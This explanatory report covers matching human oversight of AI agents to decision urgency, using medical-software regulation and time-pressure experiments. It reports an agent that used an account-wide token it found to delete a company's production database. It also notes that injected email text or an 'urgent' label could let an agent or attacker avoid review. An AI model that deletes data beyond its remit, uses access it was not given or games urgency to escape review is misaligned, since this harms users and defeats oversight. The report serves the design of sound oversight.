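# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the speed of their decisions

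## Agents, reviewers and the time a decision allows

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. Companies use agents to write and run code, manage files, submit expenses and keep computer systems running. Human oversight of an agent means that a person can direct, check, stop or correct what it does. Much of the difficulty in designing this oversight comes from timing. An agent can act in milliseconds, a bad action may cause harm within seconds or only after months, and a person needs anywhere from a few seconds to several hours to check an action properly. How these times compare determines whether a person can check an action before it happens, but the check is only worth doing if the decision matters enough.

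### From request to action

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks an agent to submit an expense claim from a pile of photographed receipts from a business trip. The agent works out the steps itself. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

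The model at the centre of an agent only proposes steps. The software around it, called the harness, receives each proposal and runs it, refuses it or holds it for a person. Harnesses also keep agents from running without limit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual controls: a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling for each step, a timeout, and a limit on how many layers of further agents an agent may start. Oversight that must be reliable belongs in the harness, because text hidden in an email or a web page can make a model abandon its instructions but does not affect a step counter.

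The running example from here on is an invented cloud-operations agent that looks after a company's rented servers. Its four tasks are to summarise logs (the servers' records of their own activity), restart a failed server, lock an employee's account during a suspected break-in, and delete an old database. Similar products are on sale. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes how its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services up) diagnoses a fault, picks a fix, checks its permissions, then executes or proposes the fix and verifies the result.

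### Where a person can enter

A person can enter this process beforehand, just before an action, while the action runs, or afterwards.

The person sets rules before the agent acts. An autonomy limit is a software-enforced bound on what the agent may do without asking. Advance authorisation is permission given beforehand for a defined action under defined conditions, for example "restart any web server that fails three health checks in a row, at most twice an hour". Microsoft's agent comes with several such rules. It starts with read-only access, runs read commands without asking anyone, and blocks delete commands whatever the other settings are. People vary a good deal in how carefully they set their own rules. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where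 the authors also work. All 17 agreed that agents need constraints. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the vendor's default settings as their oversight policy and had hardly looked at the alternatives.

An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a reviewer allows the action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a process in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the answer. In the review mode of Microsoft's agent, a restart request names the server, gives the reason and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, with buttons to approve or deny. A gate can also cover several actions, as in a mode of Anthropic's coding agent where the user reads, edits and approves a whole plan before anything runs. Other gates stop the agent only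 under certain conditions, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and the agent then hands the decision to a person. This handover is called escalation, a term that also covers one person passing a decision to another.

An agent waiting for approval of one action does not have to stop all its other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on that action, letting the rest continue, and checking the suspended steps against current conditions before they run. That check would suit server restarts, though the paper does not use this example, because a server may have recovered by the time someone approves the restart. It matters even more that the agent asks before it acts. If it asks after doing something irreversible, the request is a notification and gives no control, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting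 Systems* (2026). It also matters which actions require approval. In Microsoft's agent, the approve and deny buttons appear only for infrastructure operations, so an email goes out without them unless the customer adds a separate check.

In supervised operation, the system acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched this way. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. Stepping in was also awkward. One developer found that a redirected agent did not get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start over. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers skipped live watching because they gave agents small, quick tasks and could inspect the finished code. An operations agent working on live servers often produces no draft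 that a person could inspect before the changes take effect.

These developers discussed review after the action more than any other form of oversight. They read through the changes, ran tests and sometimes had a second model judge the work. This took longer than they expected, partly because code they had not written was slower to understand, and partly because they had to reread everything after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. Later review is a safeguard when people can undo the action, but otherwise it can only improve the next decision.

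Nobody can apply the most demanding form of oversight to every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents run long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Oversight should also be matched to the time available for the decision.

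### Time available and review time

The time available runs from the agent's proposal to the point where waiting does more harm than review can prevent. Review time is how long a person needs to check a proposal to a stated standard, not counting time in the queue. The standard has to be stated because a reviewer can confirm a server's name in five seconds but may need five minutes to make sure that a restart will not lose customers' orders.

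A calculation with invented figures shows how the time available comes about. Suppose that one restart proposal in twenty is wrong and that a wrong restart costs £10,000 in lost orders. Suppose also that the reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer stops, is 80%. Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × £10,000 = £400 of harm per proposal on average. If the failed server costs £40 for every minute it stays down, ten minutes of waiting use up the whole benefit. With $p$ for the chance that a proposal is wrong, $d$ for the detection rate, $L$ for the loss from a wrong action and $c$ for the cost of each minute's delay, the time available is

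$$T = \frac{p\,d\,L}{c}$$

Ten minutes is the longest a review can usefully take, because by then the harm from waiting equals the expected benefit of the check. This limit depends on the action and the reviewer as well as the emergency. It is longer when the proposed action is more dangerous or the reviewer is better, because there is more to gain from a check. The calculation also simplifies by assuming that each minute of delay does the same harm, when an intruder may do nothing for ten minutes and copy everything in the eleventh.

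An approval gate can work only if the request's wait in the queue, $q$, and the review time, $r$, together fit inside the time available: $q + r \le T$. The two need to be measured separately, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the age of the approval queue and the time reviewers spend on a request as separate quantities to track. The wait can be much longer than the review. In an example from Microsoft, an alert at 3:47 in the morning reports high memory use on a production server. The agent investigates, finds memory at 94% and no recent software changes, and proposes the restart that fixed the same problem before. Microsoft presents this as an incident the agent handles while the engineer sleeps, but in review mode the restart waits until somebody approves it. Reading the proposal might take a minute, while waking the person who can approve it might take twenty.

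The speed of an action is different from the time available to decide on it, so a fast agent rules out supervised operation much more often than it rules out approval. According to the machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, and the deletion led to a 30-hour outage. Nobody watching the agent could have intervened within nine seconds. But nothing suggests that the deletion was urgent, so a reviewer at an approval gate could have taken hours to decide.

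### Reversibility, and the four tasks

Reversibility is how completely, how quickly and at what cost people can undo an action. The more reversible an action is, the more people can rely on reviewing it afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that stopping or rolling back an agent is a limited safeguard, because once the agent has taken a consequential, irreversible action, there may be no earlier state to restore.

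Reversibility is partly a design choice. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, is the cloud provider Railway's own account of what appears to be the PocketOS incident. A customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent through the programming interface took effect at once. The agent found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and used the programming interface. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, which gives a person two days to reverse a deletion without slowing the command itself.

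The figures below for the cloud-operations agent are invented, though plausible for a mid-sized online business. They assume a careful review by someone who knows the system.

| Task | Time available | Review time | If the action is wrong | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise logs | 1 day | 10 minutes | An engineer starts from a misleading summary | A report is late |
| Restart a failed server | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Customers' orders are lost, at a cost of £10,000 | The outage costs £40 a minute |
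| Lock an account during a suspected break-in | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | An employee cannot work until someone unlocks the account | An intruder copies customer records |
| Delete an old database | 30 days | 3 hours | The company loses records it must keep by law | It pays another month's storage |

The restart leaves five minutes for the request to reach someone, which is plenty at midday but far too little at 3:47 in the morning. The account lock leaves too little time for review, even with a reviewer already at the screen. Locking without review is still acceptable because an administrator can undo a mistaken lock in a minute, whereas nobody can recall records copied during a delay. In the database case, the deletion is irreversible and waiting does almost no harm.

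### Why urgent decisions are hard to check

Urgent decisions often carry the highest stakes and leave the least time for review. Some high-stakes decisions can wait, as the database case shows, but an emergency is usually urgent because serious damage is already building up. That damage is a reason to check the decision carefully, but it also keeps growing during the check.

Time pressure also makes human review worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the reasons an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer answers more requests. One sign of it may be that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default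 in Claude Code* (2026). Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that review can deteriorate when requests come too often or under time pressure. A break-in, with its burst of alerts, creates both conditions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this worry in its rules for software that advises clinicians. Its January 2026 guidance singles out time-sensitive situations as ones where automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA still regulates software meant for time-critical decisions as a medical device because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation independently, as the law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington adds that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as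 time-critical. A designer of agent oversight has to specify how many minutes or hours each action allows for review.

Vendors tend to base their advice about oversight on an action's stakes alone. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends human approval for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomous operation for test systems and routine reports. This is sensible given the stakes, but it requires human approval where there is likely to be the least time for it.

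### What other fields can lend

Medicine, trading and the military have long involved decisions that come too fast for careful review. An emergency doctor acts before all the test results are back, a trading system can send thousands of orders before a trader has read one, and a ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. Regulators and commanders in these fields have had to settle what a machine may do alone and what a person must authorise. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), for example, already grades software by how important and urgent a decision is. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person is there to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. Someone supervising an AI agent does both jobs, often while using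 the same agent to do their own work.

The comparison is weak where it concerns the machines. A trading program places and cancels orders, and a missile-defence system tracks and engages targets, so engineers can write down what each is able to do and test most of it. Agents are useful because nobody has to specify their steps, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also means nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take or all the ways they might fail. According to Abdelwahab, the agent on Railway deleted a company's database as a step towards fixing something else. Findings about people, such as how well a hurried reviewer catches a machine's mistake, should therefore carry over to agents better than findings about how to keep the machine within bounds.

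## Grading decisions by significance and urgency

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (N12, 2014) gives medical regulators a grid for grading software by how directly a decision depends on it and how serious the patient's situation is. It covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as an app that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor or a program that analyzes brain scans. Most of the danger lies in the information such software gives, so the regulators needed a way to distinguish information that could kill someone from information that could do almost no harm.

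### The grid of 2014

IMDRF listed sixteen factors that can make this software more or less dangerous, including how fragile the patient is, how much the user relies on the output and whether the user can spot errors. It then built the grid on two broad factors that a manufacturer can state when describing what the software is for. Accuracy is not one of them, so an accurate stroke program and an inaccurate one get the same category if doctors use them for the same purpose. The category reflects how much depends on the output being right.

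One factor is how significant the software's information is to the healthcare decision. Software *informs* when it gathers facts or lists options and nobody will act on them in the near term. It *drives* clinical management when it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency (triage) or by helping a doctor towards a diagnosis. It *treats or diagnoses* when its output leads to immediate or near-term action.

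The other factor is how serious the patient's situation is. In a *critical* situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. In a *serious* situation, the disease is often curable and progresses at a moderate pace. Mistakes can still lead to unnecessary interventions such as biopsies, and delay can have irreversible long-term consequences. In a *non-serious* situation, the disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

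| Patient's situation | Software informs | Software drives | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. Each step left or up from the bottom right of the grid lowers the category by one until it reaches I. A step in significance therefore counts the same as a step in seriousness.

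IMDRF's first example of category IV is software that analyses brain images of patients with acute stroke. Doctors have to find out quickly whether a blocked blood vessel or bleeding caused the stroke, because a clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue after a blockage but makes bleeding worse. They use the software's output to choose a treatment at once, so its significance is "treat or diagnose". The patient is fragile, the condition threatens life and may require a major intervention, and time is short, so the situation is critical.

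Changing the software's role changes its category. If a hospital used a weaker version that only moved suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list, the category would fall to III, because triage counts as driving clinical management. A version that only collected the patient's earlier scans and notes would be in category II, because it would only inform clinical management. The patient loses brain tissue equally fast in each case, so the category falls only because people make more of the decisions.

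### How time enters the grid

IMDRF connects urgency with the user's ability to catch mistakes. It notes that critical conditions are sometimes time-critical, which could affect the user's ability to reflect on the output. IMDRF says serious conditions are normally not time-critical, so the user has a chance to detect an erroneous recommendation. It offers no experimental evidence for this link, which the next section examines.

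A category alone does not show whether a reviewer has time to answer, however, because the grid combines urgency with other factors. A situation can also count as critical because the disease is incurable, the treatment is drastic or the patients are children. Another of IMDRF's category IV examples is software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant. IMDRF says this diagnosis "may be time sensitive", but a dermatologist can usually take days over it, while a stroke doctor has minutes. IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical if patients use the software without professional support, although this does not make the disease progress faster.

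### From categories to features

In January 2025 the forum published a longer document, N81, titled *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025). N81 supplements N12 and leaves its four categories in place. Some readers of the draft thought it would replace N12, according to comments from EFPIA (2024), a federation of the European pharmaceutical industry. EFPIA proposed a sentence to rule this out, and the final text contains such a sentence.

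IMDRF now concedes that completely rigid risk categories may be neither possible nor useful for any one type of function, disease or user. N81 describes software by fifteen features, from the intended user to the way updates reach installed copies, and lists questions to ask about each, but it assigns no grades. It still describes the patient's condition as critical, serious or non-serious, but timing is now a separate feature. The questions about timing include whether the user has adequate time to review the basis for the output. Those about the patient's condition include whether a decision based on the output could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

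N81 also describes four degrees of autonomy, which fit agents better than anything in N12:

- **Non-autonomous:** a user considers the output when making a decision.
- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can step in or stop the device.
- **Conditionally autonomous:** the software acts alone on some results and passes others to a person.
- **Autonomous:** the output affects what happens next without any user intervention.

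N81 gives the example of software that searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician the patients who score above a threshold. IMDRF regards the timing as a reason for lower risk, because the output is routine and the clinician has adequate time to review it. But the clinician never hears about patients below the threshold, so more review time doesn't help if the software wrongly leaves someone out. Agents create the same problem whenever they decide which matters to bring to a person.

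### The FDA's test of time to review

US rules on decision-support software come closer to addressing time directly. Since December 2016, US law has excluded software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces (criterion 1). It must work from medical information such as that in patient records and clinical guidelines (criterion 2). It must support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing their judgement (criterion 3). It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them (criterion 4).

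In 2022, the FDA considered urgency under criterion 3, which covered whether software truly supported a clinician. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) reports that the agency judged this by the level of automation and the time-sensitivity of the decision. The FDA's January 2026 guidance considers both factors under criterion 4, which covers independent review, so software for a critical, time-sensitive decision now fails that criterion.

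Lawyers disagreed about how complete this move was. Covington reported that the FDA had removed the limit from its discussion of criterion 3, but an article in the National Law Review pointed to at least one passage that still applied it there, perhaps by oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, three weeks after the first version. The revision note, included in the consultancy Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), describes a minor correction that deletes a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. At a public briefing in March, an FDA official confirmed that time-criticality now counts only under criterion 4, according to the FDA's transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

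Some of the old wording remains. In several examples, software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific directive and supports time-critical decisions. This most plausibly means that the software fails criterion 3 because of the directive and criterion 4 because of the urgency.

The move changes why urgency matters, from being a sign that the software is directing the clinician (criterion 3) to preventing the clinician from finishing their check (criterion 4). The FDA also no longer intends to enforce its device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software may therefore recommend a single action, provided the clinician has time to check it.

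Several examples in the guidance come in pairs that differ mainly in time frame. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events can escape enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that suggests a course of care for back pain can escape enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it is acute pain after an injury.

The FDA's test is whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. This compares the time available with the time needed for review, but the FDA has not turned these examples into a fixed limit. At the March briefing, an official said that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail, and that use in acute care does not determine the result by itself.

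Regulators can judge the same kind of software differently when urgency is not defined in numbers. In 2014, IMDRF gave the example of a calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their insulin dose from what they eat, their blood glucose and their planned exercise. IMDRF placed it in category II, partly because the condition is not normally time-critical. A calculator described in almost the same words in the FDA's guidance fails criterion 4 because it supports time-critical decisions, as Innolitics' transcript shows. The difference may be that IMDRF considered the disease, which lasts for years, and the FDA considered the dose, which a patient needs around a meal. An urgency grade is more useful if it specifies the decision and gives the time in minutes, hours or days.

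The two bodies also use their rules for different purposes. In 2022, the FDA stopped using IMDRF's risk categories to decide which decision-support software it oversees, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, although the 2026 guidance still refers readers to N12 for more on grading risk. Software that fails a criterion stays under the FDA's oversight as a medical device, which can include review before sale, but it is not banned. When users have no time to check each recommendation, a regulator can still check the software beforehand. Similarly, advance authorisation lets people check an agent's urgent actions before an emergency.

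### A grid for agents

The grid below adapts these ideas to agents. Neither IMDRF nor the FDA has proposed it. N12 grades products by their intended use, before they go on sale. It prescribes no supervision while the software runs, and IMDRF states that its categories do not by themselves imply any regulatory controls. The agent grid is based on reasoning from medical practice, and no trial has tested it.

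An agent informs when it reports what it has found, recommends when it proposes something for a person to decide, and executes when it acts itself. Execution goes beyond most of what N12 covers, because IMDRF excluded software that drives a physical medical device such as an infusion pump. Significance also depends partly on the designer, since the same agent could report a suspicious login, recommend locking the account, or lock it. An approval gate turns an action the agent would have executed into a recommendation until somebody answers.

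The rows group decisions by how the time available, $T$, compares with the review time, $r$, and the wait in the queue, $q$. These rows replace IMDRF's states of the patient, which mix time with severity.

| Time available | Agent informs | Agent recommends | Agent executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long enough for the queue and the review ($T \ge q + r$) | A person can check the facts before using them | A person can check the reasons before deciding | A gate can hold the action until a person has checked it |
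| Long enough for the review alone ($r \le T < q + r$) | Checking requires someone already on hand | Checking requires someone already on hand | A gate works only with a reviewer standing by |
| Too short for the review ($T < r$) | A person uses the facts unchecked | A person accepts or rejects the advice largely on trust | A gate delays the action too long or produces an unchecked approval |

To account for severity, the designer should also ask a third question, about reversibility, which is how much harm remains after people have undone what they can. The question applies both to a wrong action and to waiting. In medicine the emphasis is on waiting, because an untreated disease can do permanent damage, but an agent may be able to do permanent damage with a single command when nothing was wrong before.

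The cells could carry numbers like those in N12, but a supervisor couldn't tell from a single number whether an agent should act or wait. A regulator deciding how closely to examine a product can reasonably add severity and urgency together, because both are reasons for more scrutiny before sale. Once an agent is running, however, the danger of an irreversible mistake is a reason to wait for a reviewer, while urgency is a reason to act without one. Copying N12 directly might put both locking an account during a break-in and deleting a database in category IV, even though the lock should happen at once and the deletion should wait.

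Designers should also ignore existing safeguards when grading a decision. In N81, IMDRF recommends sorting software by risk before considering any safeguards. It also suggests assuming at first that the software will fail, because experts have no agreed method for estimating how often it does. For an agent, this means asking what would happen if the proposed action were wrong and nobody stopped it. Otherwise a designer could call deletions low-risk because a person approves them, and later remove the approval because deletions are low-risk.

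### Grading the four tasks

The grades below use the previous section's invented figures for the cloud-operations agent. They assume that the agent is technically able to carry out each action itself.

| Task | Significance | Time available against review time | Harm left by a wrong action | Harm left by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise logs | Inform | 1 day against 10 minutes: long enough | Little, if someone notices and corrects the summary | A late report |
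| Restart a failed server | Execute | 10 minutes against 5: long enough if a reviewer starts within 5 minutes | Lost orders worth £10,000 | £40 for each minute of outage |
| Lock an account during a suspected break-in | Execute | 2 minutes against 15: too short | Little, because an administrator can unlock the account in a minute | Stolen customer records, which nobody can recall |
| Delete an old database | Execute | 30 days against 3 hours: long enough | Permanent loss of records the company must keep by law | Another month's storage bill |

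Three of the tasks have the same significance, so that column alone is little help in deciding how to supervise them. The account lock and the database deletion are opposites in every other respect, because the danger comes from delaying the lock but from carrying out the deletion. The company could make the deletion less dangerous by changing the system, for instance by adding a delay like Railway's.

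The restart is the hardest to grade because it moves to another row of the grid whenever no reviewer can start within five minutes. A quicker review may seem to be the answer. Suppose a one-minute glance catches only 40% of wrong restarts, while the careful five-minute review catches 80%. The expected benefit of the check falls from £400 to 0.05 × 0.4 × £10,000 = £200. At £40 a minute, the time available falls from ten minutes to five:

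$$T = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000}{40} = 5 \text{ minutes}$$

The one-minute glance leaves four minutes for the queue, compared with five for the careful review. With these figures, hurrying the review makes it worse and leaves less time to find a reviewer. A faster review helps only if it still catches most of the mistakes, for example because the request already contains the facts the reviewer would otherwise have to look up.

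The log summary gets the lowest grade on the assumption that someone would notice a bad summary. Engineers can correct a misleading sentence, but a summary that leaves out the first signs of a break-in may give them no reason to open the logs. The same problem arises with the prediabetes patients below the threshold. One of the questions in N81 is whether the software creates a single point of failure. If separate alarms would still report the break-in, the summary only informs. But if the company has switched those alarms off because it trusts the agent's summaries, the agent in effect decides which threats people hear about, and the task deserves a higher grade.

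### Fixed grades and changing decisions

A serious objection to any grid is that an agent's work changes too quickly for fixed tiers. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that the same AI model may do harmless creative work one moment and affect a high-stakes decision the next. Developers also keep changing models after approval, and a system can gain power without anyone deciding to give it more. In credit scoring, they write, human reviewers increasingly deferred to algorithms officially meant only to support decisions.

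Engin and Hand propose instead to measure three things continuously: how much authority an AI system has to decide, how independently it works, and who is accountable for the results. Regulators would set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence accumulates. Doctors similarly use cut-offs on the body mass index to define "overweight" and "obese". The paper is theoretical and contains no data, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that researchers still have to develop and validate the measures.

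The objection holds against giving a whole agent one grade. Under N12, software used in several kinds of situation gets the highest category that applies to any of them. A similar rule would give everything the cloud-operations agent does the same grade as a database deletion. An engineer would have to approve even log summaries, and so many requests would risk approval fatigue. Grading the agent by its most common task would be worse, because deletions might then run without any check.

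Grading each action separately avoids both results. IMDRF goes partway in N81, which recommends assessing each function of a multi-function device separately. Grading individual actions is practical with agents because the harness receives every action as a request that names a command and a target. It can look up the command in a table people wrote in advance, and check whether the target is a live system, whether a recent backup exists and whether a reviewer is on duty. The tiers stay fixed, but an action can move between them, so the same restart might go to a reviewer at midday and follow a preset rule at 3:47 in the morning.

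A fixed table with changing inputs is compatible with much of what Engin and Hand propose. They accept that categories remain essential and want to base them on continuous measurements, and the time available is one such measurement. They also warn that changing rules too often creates confusion. A fixed table gives engineers something stable to learn and test.

The grade must not depend on the agent's own account of the situation. If calling a request urgent shortened the time available for review, an agent could use the label to avoid review, and so could an attacker who hid the word "urgent" in an email the agent reads. The harness should determine the time available from the table and from independent monitoring, such as the alarm that reports a failed server. If a command is missing from the table, a cautious default is to treat the action as irreversible and hold it for a person to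 review.

Even careful grading of single actions misses harm that builds up over many of them. An agent that restarts forty servers in a row can take a business offline, though each restart may be graded as minor. N12 leaves a similar gap, because a program keeps its own category even when it is one module of a larger system. The grid therefore also needs limits on totals, such as a maximum of two restarts an hour.

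The gradual shift of authority that Engin and Hand describe is harder to catch. An approval gate officially limits an agent to recommending, but if the reviewer approves everything unread, the agent is in practice executing, even though no entry in the table has changed. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override diagnostic software. A low override rate, though, could mean either that reviewers approve proposals without reading them or that the agent is usually right. To tell which, a company has to find out whether its reviewers would stop a bad proposal.

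## How well people check machine advice when time is short

Reviewers catch fewer mistakes when they have less time to check a proposal. As checking time increases, accuracy usually rises quickly at first, then more slowly, until extra time adds almost nothing. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. *Time pressure and reward value’s influence on visual search performance and behavior* describes it as a consistent finding in research on visual search, from X-ray screening to looking for a letter among other letters.

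*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, participants were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time after two seconds or with no limit. In another, both novices and professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with thirty. So even within one task, accuracy can level off at different viewing times.

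Harder judgements need more time. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology were right in 73.2% of cases without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Accuracy can also improve suddenly rather than steadily. Someone checking a server restart may learn nothing useful during the first minute, while finding the right logs, and then see the problem at once. A time limit that works for one kind of decision is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

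### Hits, misses and false alarms

Approving a wrong proposal is a miss, stopping a good one is a false alarm, and stopping a wrong one is a hit. The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. It means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who stopped every proposal would detect 100% of the errors.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured misses and false alarms in a simulated airport security check. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, uncovering each image piece by piece with a mouse. One group had ten seconds per bag and the other had five. Both groups saw the verdict of an automated aid for half of the bags, and the aid was right 85% of the time. Participants judged 90.4% of bags correctly with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. The five-second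 group's miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher, and its false alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. Some of the extra misses may have occurred because late answers counted as "no weapon". An approval gate that lets an action through when time runs out would produce misses in the same way.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates ability from caution. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong cases from good ones, measured as the distance in standard deviations between the two on the person's scale of suspicion. The criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before raising an alarm. In the luggage experiment, the shorter limit reduced sensitivity from 2.81 to 1.96. It also raised the criterion, so participants wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon.

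The criterion helps explain why reviewers miss rare errors more often. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of both mistakes as low as possible. They should stop a proposal only if what they see is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a good one, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{F}{L}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a proposal is wrong, $L$ is the loss from a wrong action and $F$ is the loss from stopping a good one. If the two losses are equal, $\beta$ is 1 when half of all proposals are wrong and 19 when one in twenty is wrong. Assuming that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and wrong proposals, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would stop 84% of wrong proposals when half are wrong, 32% when one in twenty is wrong and 10% when one in a hundred is wrong. The reviewer is equally able in all three cases, but is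 right to be less suspicious when wrong proposals are rarer.

The detection rate can be restored if approving a wrong proposal costs much more than stopping a good one. In the restart example, a wrong restart costs £10,000. If stopping a good restart costs £500 in extra downtime, $\beta$ falls to 0.95 even when only one proposal in twenty is wrong, and the reviewer should catch 85% of wrong proposals. Actual reviewers may weigh the costs differently, especially if colleagues complain about every delay while somebody else bears the losses from a bad approval.

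Rare errors probably also shorten the search. A reviewer can stop as soon as they find a fault, but must look everywhere to be sure there is none. Participants in the luggage experiment, particularly those with less time, gave up early on bags that contained no weapon. Half of the bags contained one, so the participants had far more reason to keep looking than a reviewer whose last fifty requests were all fine.

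### Experiments with time limits

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that hurried people accept more bad advice. In the study, 316 online participants used logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Everyone had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Half of the groups also saw clocks, one of which recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the table below, bad advice means a weaker or wrong medicine, and choosing a weaker medicine counts as half correct in the accuracy scores.

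| When the AI's advice appeared | Accuracy, no clock → clock | Time per alien, no clock → clock | Bad advice accepted, no clock → clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 s → 44 s | – |
| Before the participant answered | 77% → 74% | 76 s → 41 s | 41% → 59% |
| After the participant's first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 s → 55 s | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, time pressure hardly changed accuracy. Participants accepted much more bad advice, but they made up for it by following good advice quickly. A company that tracked only the share of correct decisions would notice little harm while its reviewers became much worse at stopping errors. The 59% figure probably overstates how often people would approve something dangerous, since participants could check that a weaker medicine worked and reasonably stop there.

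A time limit did not make experts follow wrong AI advice more often, but it may have made doing so more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. Each time, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers looked for cases in which a participant had first placed an image on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side.

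This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. However, the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. A likely reason is that participants gave the AI more weight when short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The difference in average error is based on only 19 cases in each condition, which varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance.

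The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so participants must have accepted more than 7% of the bad advice. Experience helped, as participants with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

Accurate advice can help people most when they have the least time. Hua and colleagues showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system and could then change their own. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was larger with two seconds than with ten. Final accuracy was almost the same at all three time limits (77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8%).

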